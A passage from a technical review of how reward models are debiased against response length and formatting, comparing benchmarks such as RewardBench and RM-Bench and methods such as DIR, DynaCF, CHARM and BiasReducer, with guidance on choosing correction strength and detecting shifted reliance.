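The original RewardBench had a fifth section, Prior Sets, with about 17,000 pairs mainly from older collections of human preferences. Lambert's team gave it half weight, partly because its labels are noisy. Huang and colleagues average only the other four sections, so their score leaves out the part closest to held-out human preferences.

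The two parts can give very different results. Tulu-2-DPO-70B is a chat model trained directly on comparisons, and its rewards come from its output probabilities. It scored 97.5% on Chat but 52.8% on Prior Sets, barely better than guessing. FsfairX, an ordinary reward model, scored 99.4% on Chat and 74.9% on Prior Sets. Some of the gap between the two parts reflects disagreement among the human annotators.

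Malik's team avoided preference labels because it considers them too subjective to use as a training target. A steady score on RewardBench 2 therefore means a debiased model still picks accurate, safe and relevant responses about as often as before. It is weak evidence of how much detail or structure people want.

### How length and formatting are distributed

Huang and colleagues found that a rule that always picks the shorter response scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its Chat Hard category. In the human preference data discussed earlier, the longer response won between 55.7% and 66% of the time.

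Shinoda and colleagues held out 500 RewardBench pairs for tuning and tested on the rest. Their published percentages fit a test set of 2,410 pairs, with the preferred response longer in 885, shorter in 1,210 and equally long in 315. Excluding ties, the preferred response is longer in only 42% of pairs.

Two sections probably account for much of this. In one, the right response to a harmful request is a refusal, which is usually short. In the other, Chat Hard, many rejected responses look polished but answer a different question. Elsewhere, Lambert's team sometimes controlled for length. For example, one Chat subset pairs two models whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters.

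Formatting is even less balanced. The percentages for bold type are consistent with 50 pairs in which the preferred response has more of it and only three in which the rejected response does. RewardBench is therefore a poor test of whether a model overvalues bold type. Exclamation marks are more balanced, with more in the preferred response in 141 pairs and more in the rejected response in 97.

Length probably favours the right response in RewardBench 2's Safety subset, where one response declines and three comply. In the Focus subset, the right and wrong responses all come from models answering ordinary prompts, so they are likely to be similar in style.

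### Why an unchanged score is weak evidence

With 42% of pairs aligned, a model's total on RewardBench rises if it gains more than 0.73 points on opposed pairs for each point it loses on aligned ones. On the human test sets used for FiMi-RM and ODIN, the break-even figures were 1.38 and 1.94. Suppose debiasing costs 10 points on aligned pairs and gains 8 on opposed pairs:

| Test set | Aligned pairs | Change in total |
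|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, without ties | 42% | +0.4 points |
| FiMi-RM's test set | 58% | −2.4 points |
| ODIN's test set | 66% | −3.9 points |

The same change in the model looks harmless on RewardBench and costly on human votes.

Many RewardBench pairs are also too easy to reveal a moderate change in how much weight a reward model puts on length. One Chat subset compares GPT-4 Turbo with the far weaker Alpaca 7B, and a reward model can usually tell their answers apart however much weight it puts on length. Pairs that differ mostly in style are rare. Lambert's team describe one subset of 37 pairs this way. The answers in each pair had similar GPT-4 scores, and the team accepted either a short or a long answer as the preferred one if there was a reason for it.

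However, Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models they had trained and found that accuracy on PPE Preference, the benchmark of real human preferences, had a correlation of 0.94 with the RewardBench score and 0.89 with the RewardBench 2 score. A model that scores much higher on either version of RewardBench is therefore likely to agree with people more often.

A correlation of 0.94 between RewardBench scores and human-preference accuracy is too loose to rule out a small loss. The part of human-preference accuracy it leaves unpredicted has a standard deviation about a third as large as the total. If accuracy varied across models with a standard deviation of four points, predictions from RewardBench would typically miss by 1.4 points, and many of the losses in the earlier comparisons were no larger than that. The 17 models also differed in base model, training data and settings, not in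 how strongly they had been corrected for length. Debiasing changes how a model responds to length, which is distributed differently in RewardBench than in human votes, so the correlation may not hold for debiased models.

RewardBench may be less reliable for comparing the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found that top models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of policies trained with those models. Malik's team found that the two versions of RewardBench agree less closely on other developers' models than on the team's own, and suggests that some developers may have fitted their models to the first version.

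### Length calibration on 33 reward models

Huang's team applied their locally weighted regression to 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024. They fitted it separately for each model on all 5,970 responses, without using the labels. This raised the RewardBench score by an average of 2.93 points. Applying a length penalty before the regression raised it by 3.11.

Accuracy fell for only five models with the regression and four with the combined method, by about a point at most. The average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

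The paper analyses only the Chat Hard section separately. Gains from the regression on that section correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model had favoured length, compared with 0.47 for the overall score. This fits the idea that correction helps the most biased models most. But always picking the shorter response scores 90% on Chat Hard, so almost any push towards short answers would help a model that favours long ones.

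Chat Hard contains 15% of the pairs but counts for a quarter of the score. A gain of 12.4 points on Chat Hard alone would produce the whole 3.11-point gain in the average. The paper gives no separate results for Chat, Safety and Reasoning, so scores in those sections could have fallen even though the average rose.

Huang's team also varied the strength of the correction. Subtracting the full estimated effect of length brought the correlation between reward and length close to zero, but the average gain was largest when they subtracted 1.4 times that effect. At that strength, the models should tend to score shorter responses higher. The team notes that the ideal correlation on RewardBench is slightly negative, because the shorter response is more often the correct one. A developer who tuned the correction on RewardBench would therefore end up with a preference for short responses that most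 human preference data does not support.

Applying the same regression to a count of headers, lists and bold strings gained 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. The team suggest that the two features overlap, which their method does not account for.

Averages can also hide a large drop in a single model. On 46 models of the same type as Tulu-2-DPO-70B, the regression raised benchmark scores by 1.6 points on average. A simpler version, which subtracts the average score of responses of similar length, helped most of them but lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's benchmark score from 71.5% to 49.9%.

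### The starting bias decides the result

Shinoda and colleagues report RewardBench accuracy separately for aligned and opposed pairs. The last column below converts their totals into a number of pairs.

| Reward model | Aligned | Opposed | All | Net change in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% | |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% | +72 |
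| FsfairX, length regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% | +82 |
| FsfairX, neuron edit | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% | +3 |
| GRM, original | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% | |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 89.1% | +4 |
| GRM, length regression | 90.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% | −6 |
| GRM, neuron edit | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% | +4 |

Before the length penalty, FsfairX had a 17-point gap between aligned and opposed pairs. When the two responses differed in length, it scored the longer one higher in 53% of pairs, although the longer one was right in only 42%. With the penalty, it lost 15 aligned pairs and gained 87 opposed ones, a far larger difference than chance would explain.

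GRM was almost balanced, scoring the longer response higher in 44% of these pairs. With the same penalty, it lost 16 aligned pairs and gained 20 opposed ones. A net gain of four pairs from at least 36 changed decisions could easily be chance. The neuron edit made no measurable difference to either model. Shinoda's team report that it improved accuracy on length-opposed pairs, but by only one pair out of 1,210 for each model.

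A different mix of pairs would change the result for GRM. If the length penalty had the same effect within each group on a test set with 58% aligned pairs, FsfairX would still gain 2.0 points, but GRM would lose 0.35. With 66% aligned pairs, FsfairX would gain 1.3 points and GRM would lose 0.6. The changes on ordinary human votes would probably differ in size, because those pairs are harder. Still, FsfairX overweighted length enough for the penalty to help on all of these mixes, while GRM did not.

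GRM was balanced on RewardBench, but style still affected its scores, since its gap between Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench was slightly larger than FsfairX's. The content differences on RewardBench may be large enough to outweigh GRM's bias. A tester who looked only at RewardBench might therefore conclude that GRM needs no correction.

RewardBench also does not detect over-correction. The length regression raised FsfairX's RewardBench score by 3.4 points, the most of the three methods, even though it reversed the model's style bias on RM-Bench.

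### Methods that retrain the model

Li and colleagues report that DIR, their mutual-information penalty, consistently outperformed existing debiasing methods in tests that included RM-Bench and RewardBench. A retrained reward model can score better because of weaker bias, better data or more training. DynaCF and CHARM each have a baseline that helps separate these causes.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the training pairs and change how much each one counts. Before training, they use simple rules to make versions of each preferred response with plainer formatting, wording or tone. During training, they repeatedly check how the current model scores these versions. A pair's sensitivity $s$ is the average change in the margin over the rejected response, plus a penalty for each version that now loses to it. The pair's weight in the ordinary loss is

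$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

so pairs whose result depends heavily on presentation count less. The altered responses never serve as training examples themselves. The baseline is the same Qwen3 model trained on the same human preference data with equal weights.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, start from a different bias. They noticed that reward models overrate certain language models, especially ones already tuned on preferences. CHARM takes responses to 20,000 prompts from one overrated model, $O$, and a reference model, $R$. Their ratings on Chatbot Arena, which come from human votes, imply how often $O$ should win:

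$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

The team add a constant to all of $O$'s scores so that the reward model's average predicted win rate matches this figure. They then relabel the pairs with the adjusted scores and train the reward model further on them. As a control, they train another copy on the same responses, labelled with the unadjusted scores.

The table uses these baselines. The standard benchmark is the full RewardBench for DynaCF and only Chat Hard for CHARM.

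| Reward model | Change in training data | Standard benchmark | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DynaCF** | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | Weights only | 83.2 → 85.5 (+2.3) | 69.0 → 73.1 (+4.1) | 41.3 → 50.0 (+8.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | Weights only | 86.9 → 87.5 (+0.6) | 72.2 → 74.2 (+2.0) | 49.8 → 54.4 (+4.6) |
| **CHARM** | | | | |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | New labels | 88.8 → 89.4 (+0.6) | 70.0 → 71.5 (+1.5) | 47.6 → 49.3 (+1.7) |
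| FsfairX | New labels | 65.1 → 65.7 (+0.6) | 67.6 → 68.5 (+0.9) | 45.8 → 45.4 (−0.4) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | New labels | 62.5 → 65.1 (+2.6) | 65.2 → 65.2 (0.0) | 40.0 → 36.3 (−3.7) |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | New labels | 68.8 → 68.9 (+0.1) | 68.4 → 69.0 (+0.6) | 49.8 → 48.3 (−1.5) |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | New labels | 58.7 → 57.8 (−0.9) | 65.8 → 66.0 (+0.2) | 35.3 → 34.8 (−0.5) |

DynaCF gives the better evidence that a reward model can become less biased without scoring lower on a standard benchmark. Easy accuracy hardly changed, and Normal accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the smaller model and 1.4 on the larger. Removing a style bonus would not produce these results by itself, so the reweighting seems to have improved the models' judgement of content as well. Much of the bias remained, since the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy fell only from 50 points to 41 on the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36 on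 the larger.

The gains were smaller on the standard benchmarks, particularly for the larger model. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-4B rose from 63.5% to 66.1%, and Qwen3-8B only from 67.9% to 68.0%. The larger model gained 2.9 points on Safety, so its accuracy on the other five sections must have fallen by about half a point on average. These are single scores without error bars, and a drop that small could come from the random seed.

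When Liu and Miao's team computed the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's RM-Bench average fell to 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which shortcuts to use, so how its scores change when responses are altered poorly predicts which pairs will cause problems later in training.

By contrast, patterning and Bharadwaj's retraining on added pairs both lowered the standard score.

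Comparing a debiased model only with the original can overstate the benefit of debiasing, because further training alone can raise the score. In CHARM's control, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 64.7% to 65.2% on RM-Bench after further training on the unadjusted labels, and CHARM's labels did not raise that average further. Across five models, CHARM reports an average gain of 0.74 points over the originals, compared with about 0.64 over the controls. Even the smaller gain may come from better data rather than less bias, since the new labels include information from Chatbot Arena's votes.

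Zhu and colleagues argue that CHARM makes reward models more robust to style because average scores for RM-Bench's three styles moved closer together after calibration. The accuracies in the table support this claim only for Skywork. For the other four models, Easy accuracy rose and Hard accuracy fell relative to the control, widening the gap between them. RM-Mistral-7B's gap grew from 47 to 53 points, while its Chat Hard score improved by 2.6 points, or about 12 pairs.

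## Choosing how strongly to correct

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as the size of a length penalty or the weight of an extra term in the training loss. Most published comparisons test each method at only one setting. A method may then look harmful only because the correction was too strong, or harmless only because it was too weak to have any effect. Testing several strengths can show whether either happened.

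### Drawing the trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots preference accuracy against dependence on the feature as the correction gets stronger. The illustrative model used earlier shows its typical shape. People there give length a weight of 0.3 and the reward model gives it 0.8. Suppose a correction removes some share of the reward model's weight:

| Share removed | Remaining weight on length | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, opposed pairs |
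|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 73.4% | 52.2% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 74.7% | 58.6% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 75.6% | 65.5% |
| 62.5% | 0.3 | 75.7% | 68.9% |
| 75% | 0.2 | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 0 | 74.3% | 78.0% |
| 125% | −0.2 | 72.0% | 82.6% |
| 150% | −0.4 | 69.1% | 86.0% |

Agreement peaks where the reward model gives the feature the same weight people do, and the curve is almost flat around the peak. Telling the 50% setting from the best one would take more than 100,000 test pairs. Accuracy can therefore rule out settings that are clearly too weak or too strong, but choosing among the rest requires a target for the feature, such as how often people choose the longer response.

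To draw such a curve for a real reward model, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the human-labelled pairs by prompt into a set for fitting the correction, a validation set and a final test set.
2. Pick a range of strengths that includes zero and at least one setting that is clearly too strong. Otherwise the curve may end before its peak.
3. At each strength, measure dependence on the feature and validation accuracy, with aligned and opposed pairs shown separately. Methods that retrain the model need several runs per setting.
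4. Choose a strength on the validation set and run the final test once.

The final test has to use separate data because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If eight settings were equally good and chance moved each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score would be about 0.7 points above its true value on average. The validation pairs should also resemble the human judgements that matter, because tuning on RewardBench favours over-correction.

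### A sweep of the weight in the training loss

Li and colleagues published one of the few full sweeps, for their method DIR, which adds a debiasing term with weight $\lambda$ to the ordinary preference loss. To define that term, let $\Delta h_i$ be the model's internal representation of the preferred response in pair $i$ minus that of the rejected one, and let $b_i$ be 1 if the preferred response is longer and 0 otherwise. A small classifier $q$ tries to predict $b_i$ from $\Delta h_i$. Over a batch of $B$ pairs, the term is

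$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiasing}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

This compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well it predicts labels drawn from the whole batch. The difference is near zero when the representation carries no information about which response is longer. (The paper prints the term with a minus sign in front, which would encourage the model to store that information, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.)

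The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight on removing information about length relative to fitting human choices. A reward model that guesses at random has a preference loss of 0.69, and a representation can carry at most 0.69 nats of information about a yes-or-no label. The preference loss and the debiasing term are therefore on a similar scale at $\lambda = 1$, while the debiasing term can dominate at $\lambda = 10$.

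If the debiasing term succeeded completely, $\Delta h$ would contain no information about $b$. The score margins of aligned and opposed pairs would then have the same distribution, so the model would be equally accurate on both. This would also have a side effect: where people value length to some extent, the model would give it less weight than they do.

Li's team trained Llama 3.1 8B on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and measured accuracy on RewardBench and the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench:

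| $\lambda$ | RewardBench accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 0.533 |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 0.510 |
| 0.3 | 91.5% | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 0.480 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.468 |
| 2 | 91.2% | 0.440 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 0.415 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 0.406 |

Accuracy peaked at $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1. Accuracy at those two settings differs by only about three RewardBench pairs, so choosing 1 for its lower correlation is reasonable. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowered the correlation by 0.065 and raised accuracy by a point. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowered the correlation by another 0.062 but reduced accuracy by five points.

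The paper describes the bias at $\lambda = 1$ as substantially reduced. That setting did achieve about half of the reduction seen anywhere in the sweep, but the correlation was still seven-eighths of its original value. The RM-Bench accuracies also give a different picture of how much bias remained:

| $\lambda$ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 72.3% | 42.8% | +46.5 |
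| 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% | +41.1 |
| 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% | +10.4 |

By this measure, $\lambda = 1$ achieved only about 15% of the reduction that $\lambda = 10$ did. The share may be even smaller, because the three scores for $\lambda = 1$ do not match the published average, but would if Hard accuracy were about 45.5%. The correlation probably changed so little because part of it reflects differences between prompts, not a preference for length.

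The two benchmarks therefore favour different settings. RewardBench accuracy is highest around $\lambda = 1$, but the RM-Bench average is highest at $\lambda = 10$, at 70.2% compared with 69.4% at $\lambda = 1$. The five-point loss on RewardBench still suggests real damage at $\lambda = 10$, because the right response on that benchmark is more often the shorter one, so a weaker preference for length should have helped. Li's team chose $\lambda$ on these same benchmarks, so their scores at $\lambda = 1$ are slightly optimistic. They did not measure accuracy on ordinary human votes as they varied $\lambda$.

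### A sweep measured on policies

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang et al.) reports a larger sweep, but it measures the trained policies, not the reward models' accuracy. The penalty makes scores similar across responses grouped by length, and the paper tests it in two forms. The unconditional form compares all responses. The conditional form compares preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and rejected only with rejected, so longer responses can still score higher on average if people prefer them more often.

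The team combined five weights on the penalty (0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 100) with three ways of grouping lengths and four limits on how far the policy could move from its starting point, which made 60 policies. For comparison, they trained 56 policies with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Each policy's score was

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

against the starting policy, so 50 means the two were level.

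In the plots of score against response length, the smoothed curves for both forms of the penalty lie above the curve for the ordinary reward model. The new method also has the better Pareto front, the set of runs that no other run beats on both score and length. In a separate test, the team ranked 50 responses to each prompt using reward models trained with different penalty weights. Heavier weights moved shorter responses up the ranking, so the weight controls how much the reward model favours length.

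The comparison was less even than 60 runs against 56, because only 24 of the 56 had a length penalty large enough to matter. Four of the seven penalties were 0.00001 or smaller, including zero, and at 0.00001 a response 1,000 tokens longer loses only 0.01 points of reward. The runs with these penalties pull down the comparison group's smoothed curve. The Pareto front is a fairer comparison because it ignores poor runs, but it is still limited by how few runs had a meaningful penalty.

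Another of the team's experiments shows why bias should be measured alongside accuracy. They trained policies to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. The conditional penalty reduced bias the most, but the policies trained with it classified only about 60% of reviews correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the unconditional penalty. A classifier that guessed at random would have no bias but would get only half the reviews right.

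### Setting a limit on lost accuracy

*BiasReducer* describes a method that chooses its strength by an explicit rule. It leaves the language model alone and edits only the reward head, the weights $w$ that turn the internal representation $h$ into a score. It works in five steps:

1. **Detect the features.** A small encoder learns to estimate seven features from the representation: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It learns from measured differences between responses and, for most features, from controlled rewrites. The estimates are rough, with an average correlation of 0.55 with the measured features on held-out data.
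2. **Find a direction for each feature.** The direction $C$ is the covariance between the representation and the encoder's estimate $z$ of the feature, so it shows how the representation tends to change as the feature increases.
3. **Edit the reward head.** The method removes some of the head's weight along that direction:

$$w(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

4. **Choose the strength.** For each feature, the method tries twelve values of $\lambda$ from 0.125 to 2. It keeps the one that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on 13,172 validation pairs by no more than two points.
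5. **Choose the features for a new dataset.** The method ranks the features by how strongly the original scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. This takes responses and scores but no human preferences. One version applies only the top edit. Another combines up to four, with the same two-point limit on their total cost.

At $\lambda = 1$, the new scores are uncorrelated with $z$ on the training responses, because their covariance with $z$, $w(1)^\top C$, is zero. Smaller values of $\lambda$ leave some of the correlation, and larger values reverse its sign.

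The change in every score is proportional to $\lambda$, so the rule in the fourth step picks the largest value within the limit. This can go past full removal, and past the strength that agrees best with people. In the illustrative table above, a two-point limit would allow 125% removal but not 150%, so the rule would choose 125%. The resulting model would penalise length and agree with people 72.0% of the time, whereas removing 62.5% would give 75.7% agreement. Similarly, the method used a strength of 1.5 for length on one benchmark with one of the real models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B.

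Two points is also a generous limit, since many of the accuracy losses measured on human votes were smaller. The real loss may exceed two points, because the validation pairs come from the dataset that Li's team used for DIR. They report that its preferred responses average 623 tokens and its rejected ones 707, counting the prompts. Reducing the reward for length probably lowers accuracy less on these pairs than on ordinary votes, where people more often choose the longer response.

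The paper tests the method on five reward models and three benchmarks. These are the results for the version that combines edits:

| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% → 66.9% | 22.9% → 39.7% | 73.9% → 75.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% → 54.1% | 36.2% → 43.6% | 70.1% → 78.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% → 55.4% | 20.3% → 56.1% | 63.2% → 76.6% |
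| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% → 63.9% | 50.7% → 69.6% | 57.8% → 63.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% → 63.9% | 34.1% → 45.2% | 70.1% → 74.7% |
| Average gain (points) | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |

The paper's text lists the benchmarks in a different order from the gains, so the 18-point gain can be misread as the result for JudgeBiasBench. The version with a single edit gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Further training with an adapted form of RRM, the method that adds responses from other prompts, gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points.

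### Tests that reward a bias against style

RM-Bench-Hard is the Hard accuracy from RM-Bench, measured on pairs in which the wrong response has the richer style. The paper's team built Arena-StyleConflict by sampling 1,000 pairs from a set of 140,000 human votes. In each sampled pair, one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much Markdown, but the voter did not choose it.

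Always picking the shorter response would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, and always picking the plainer one would score 100% on RM-Bench-Hard. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show whether a model has stopped favouring style or started penalising it. In the illustrative table, agreement on opposed pairs keeps rising as the correction gets stronger, from 68.9% at the best setting to 86.0% at the most extreme, while overall agreement falls by more than six points.

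The paper's results suggest this happens in practice. On GRM-Llama3.1-8B, a single edit at the strength the rule selected gained 9.2 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 8.4 on Arena-StyleConflict, while full removal gained 22.8 and 22.0. The rule always selects the largest strength allowed, so full removal presumably lowered ordinary preference accuracy by more than two points. Full removal therefore probably agreed less with people than the selected edit did, despite scoring much higher on both benchmarks.

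The main results and appendix don't report Easy accuracy or accuracy on feature-aligned pairs. The two-point limit is the only check that covers both kinds of pair, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy each final model lost. The unreported loss could be large enough to matter. If 58% of pairs are aligned, as in FiMi-RM's test set, a 13-point drop in accuracy on aligned pairs would cancel an 18-point gain on opposed pairs.

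The missing half of the test would be easy to build from the pairs the team discarded, in which people chose the longer response. A tester could keep both kinds of pair in their natural proportions and report the accuracy on each.

### One strength or several

The paper also compares ways of setting the strength, using the version with a single edit:

| How the strength was set | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
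|---|---|---|---|
| Half removal for every feature | +1.3 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| Full removal for every feature | +7.7 | +12.6 | +4.1 |
| One shared strength, chosen on validation data | +5.0 | +9.7 | +4.2 |
| A separate strength for each feature | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |

Separate correction strengths beat a shared one on all three benchmarks. But they also let the method edit some features more heavily, and heavier edits tend to score higher on one-sided tests whether or not the reward model agrees better with people. A fair comparison would use settings that lose the same amount of preference accuracy.

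Other results also suggest that one strength will not suit every feature. Li's team planted a formatting bias in a training set by adding a few pairs in which bold text was labelled as better than the same words without it. The ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time. DIR at $\lambda = 1$ reduced this to 51.2%, close to the 50% expected when the wording is identical. The same coefficient had removed only a small part of the length bias. Corrections for different features can also interfere with one another. In a test with both length and sycophancy, the length term alone lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.481 to 0.424, but adding a sycophancy term of equal weight raised it back to 0.445.

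The effect of a given correction strength also varies between reward models. In *BiasReducer*, fully removing the top-ranked feature raised RM-Mistral-7B's score on Arena-StyleConflict by 21.5 points but InternLM2-7B's by only 4.3.

Choosing edits separately for each dataset had mixed results in the same paper. Compared with always using the edit that did best on the validation data, it gained 5.6 points more on Arena-StyleConflict and 5.0 more on JudgeBiasBench, but 0.4 less on RM-Bench-Hard. It needs little data, since choosing from 100 response pairs gave the same edit as using the full set in 89% of trials. Bu and colleagues' adaptive method instead learns a weight on length for each prompt.

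Bu's method learns from human choices which prompts call for long answers. The selection step in *BiasReducer* is based only on how strongly the scores depend on each feature, not on whether people in the new dataset want that dependence. The method may therefore choose to remove length even if they prefer detailed answers and the reward model has learned this correctly. A few hundred human choices from the new dataset would show whether they prefer longer responses.

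## Checking whether reliance has moved to another feature

Debiasing can reduce a reward model's reliance on length by the right amount while increasing its reliance on bold type or a confident tone. Neither preference accuracy nor the correlation between score and length will reveal this. To detect it, the tester has to measure how strongly the scores depend on each of several features, using the same responses before and after debiasing.

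### Reliance with the other features held fixed

Lamparth and colleagues define reliance formally. Let $\Phi$ be the list of measured features of a response, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_K$, and let $r$ be its score. The linear reliance of the score on the features is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a chosen set of prompts and responses. When every feature has mean zero, these are the coefficients of an ordinary regression of the score on all the features together.

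The linear correction for feature $i$ is then

$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

Lamparth's team prove that this brings the reliance on feature $i$ to zero and leaves every other reliance unchanged. Regressing $\phi_i$ on the whole list of features gives a coefficient of 1 on $\phi_i$ itself and 0 on everything else, so subtracting any multiple of $\phi_i$ changes only the coefficient on $\phi_i$. The same argument applies to a fixed length penalty.

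This guarantee applies only to the data used to estimate $g$. In one of the team's simulated cases, the score depends on both a feature and its square. Moving the feature's average from 0 to −1.5 changed the estimated reliance from 1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting the first estimate on the responses averaging −1.5 would push the reliance from −1.4 to −2.4, further from zero.

The guarantee also requires a regression on all the features at once. Suppose length $\ell$ and formatting $m$ both have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.5, and the reward is

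$$r = 0.6\,\ell + 0.3\,m$$

A regression on length alone gives a coefficient of $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, because length gets credit for the formatting that tends to come with it. Subtracting $0.75\,\ell$ leaves

$$r' = -0.15\,\ell + 0.3\,m$$

The covariance of this score with length is $-0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0$, so a tester who checked only the correlation would conclude that the model has no length bias. But when two responses are equally formatted, the model now scores the longer one lower.

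Retraining can increase the weight on formatting, which subtraction can't do. Suppose the training labels reward the two features in the original proportions, but the new model has no access to length. Its best fit puts a weight of $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ on formatting, twice the original, because formatting stands in for length.

| Correction | Weight on length | Weight on formatting | Correlation with length | Correlation with formatting |
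|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Subtract, regressing on length alone | −0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Subtract, regressing on both | 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Retrain without length | 0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A model retrained under the constraint of zero correlation with length, which is ODIN's target, would end up in the second row.

The correlation with formatting rises in all three corrected models, but the weight on formatting rises only in the last. Even an unchanged weight can have more influence on which response scores higher. The original model scores a response that is one unit longer 0.3 higher than a response with one unit more formatting. After the correction based on both features, the formatted response scores 0.3 higher, because length no longer adds to the score. Testers should therefore report each feature's raw coefficient and that coefficient divided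 by the standard deviation of the scores. Lamparth's team recommend publishing that standard deviation before and after any correction.

### Running the check on fixed data

1. Choose the features before seeing any results. A reasonable minimum is length, Markdown, hedging or stated confidence, and flattery. Counting is enough for the first two. For the others, use a list of phrases or ratings from a language model, and check a sample of the ratings by hand.
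2. Score several responses to each prompt with both reward models. Subtract each prompt's average from its scores and features, so that differences between prompts don't count as reliance.
3. Regress each model's scores on all the features together, measured in the same units for both models. Then regress the difference between the two scores on the same features. This gives the change in each coefficient directly, usually with a smaller standard error than comparing two separate regressions.
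4. Where answers can be checked, add correctness to the regression. Otherwise a feature that tends to accompany good answers gets credit for their quality.
5. Rewrite a sample of responses to change one feature at a time, using Reber's double-rewriting method. Score the rewrites with both models and compare the average effects.

A shift in reliance to another feature is credible when it appears in both the regression and the rewrites, because the two methods have different weaknesses. The regression covers natural responses but can miss a feature that nobody measured, while the rewrites isolate a feature better but may sound artificial.

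Testing four features at the usual 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, so a threshold of 1.25% for each is safer. Correlation between features also makes the coefficients less precise. With two features, a correlation of 0.5 increases the standard errors by 15%, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them 2.3 times as large. When the correlation is that high, the answer has to come from the rewrites.

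### What three kinds of probe removed

Fein and colleagues tested several biases on the same five reward models, using the edit that removes one direction from the model's internal representation just before the reward head. They call such a direction a probe. Four models are recent, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder.

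To test reliance on length, the team had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems repeatedly, then kept one right and one wrong solution to each. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then expanded the right solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one, before and after the edit.

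| Reward model | Right solution concise | Right solution verbose | Verbose minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |

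The gap narrowed in every model, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Before the edit, DeBERTa performed at about chance on solutions of ordinary length. Its 83.7% came from favouring long responses, and nothing replaced that preference after the edit removed it. The recent models' penalty on verbose solutions may be partly reasonable, since a model prompted to add context can also add mistakes.

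The uncertainty probe separates answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" from the same answers stated directly. Before the edit, hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. After the edit, the effect ranged from a 4-point gain to a 2-point loss.

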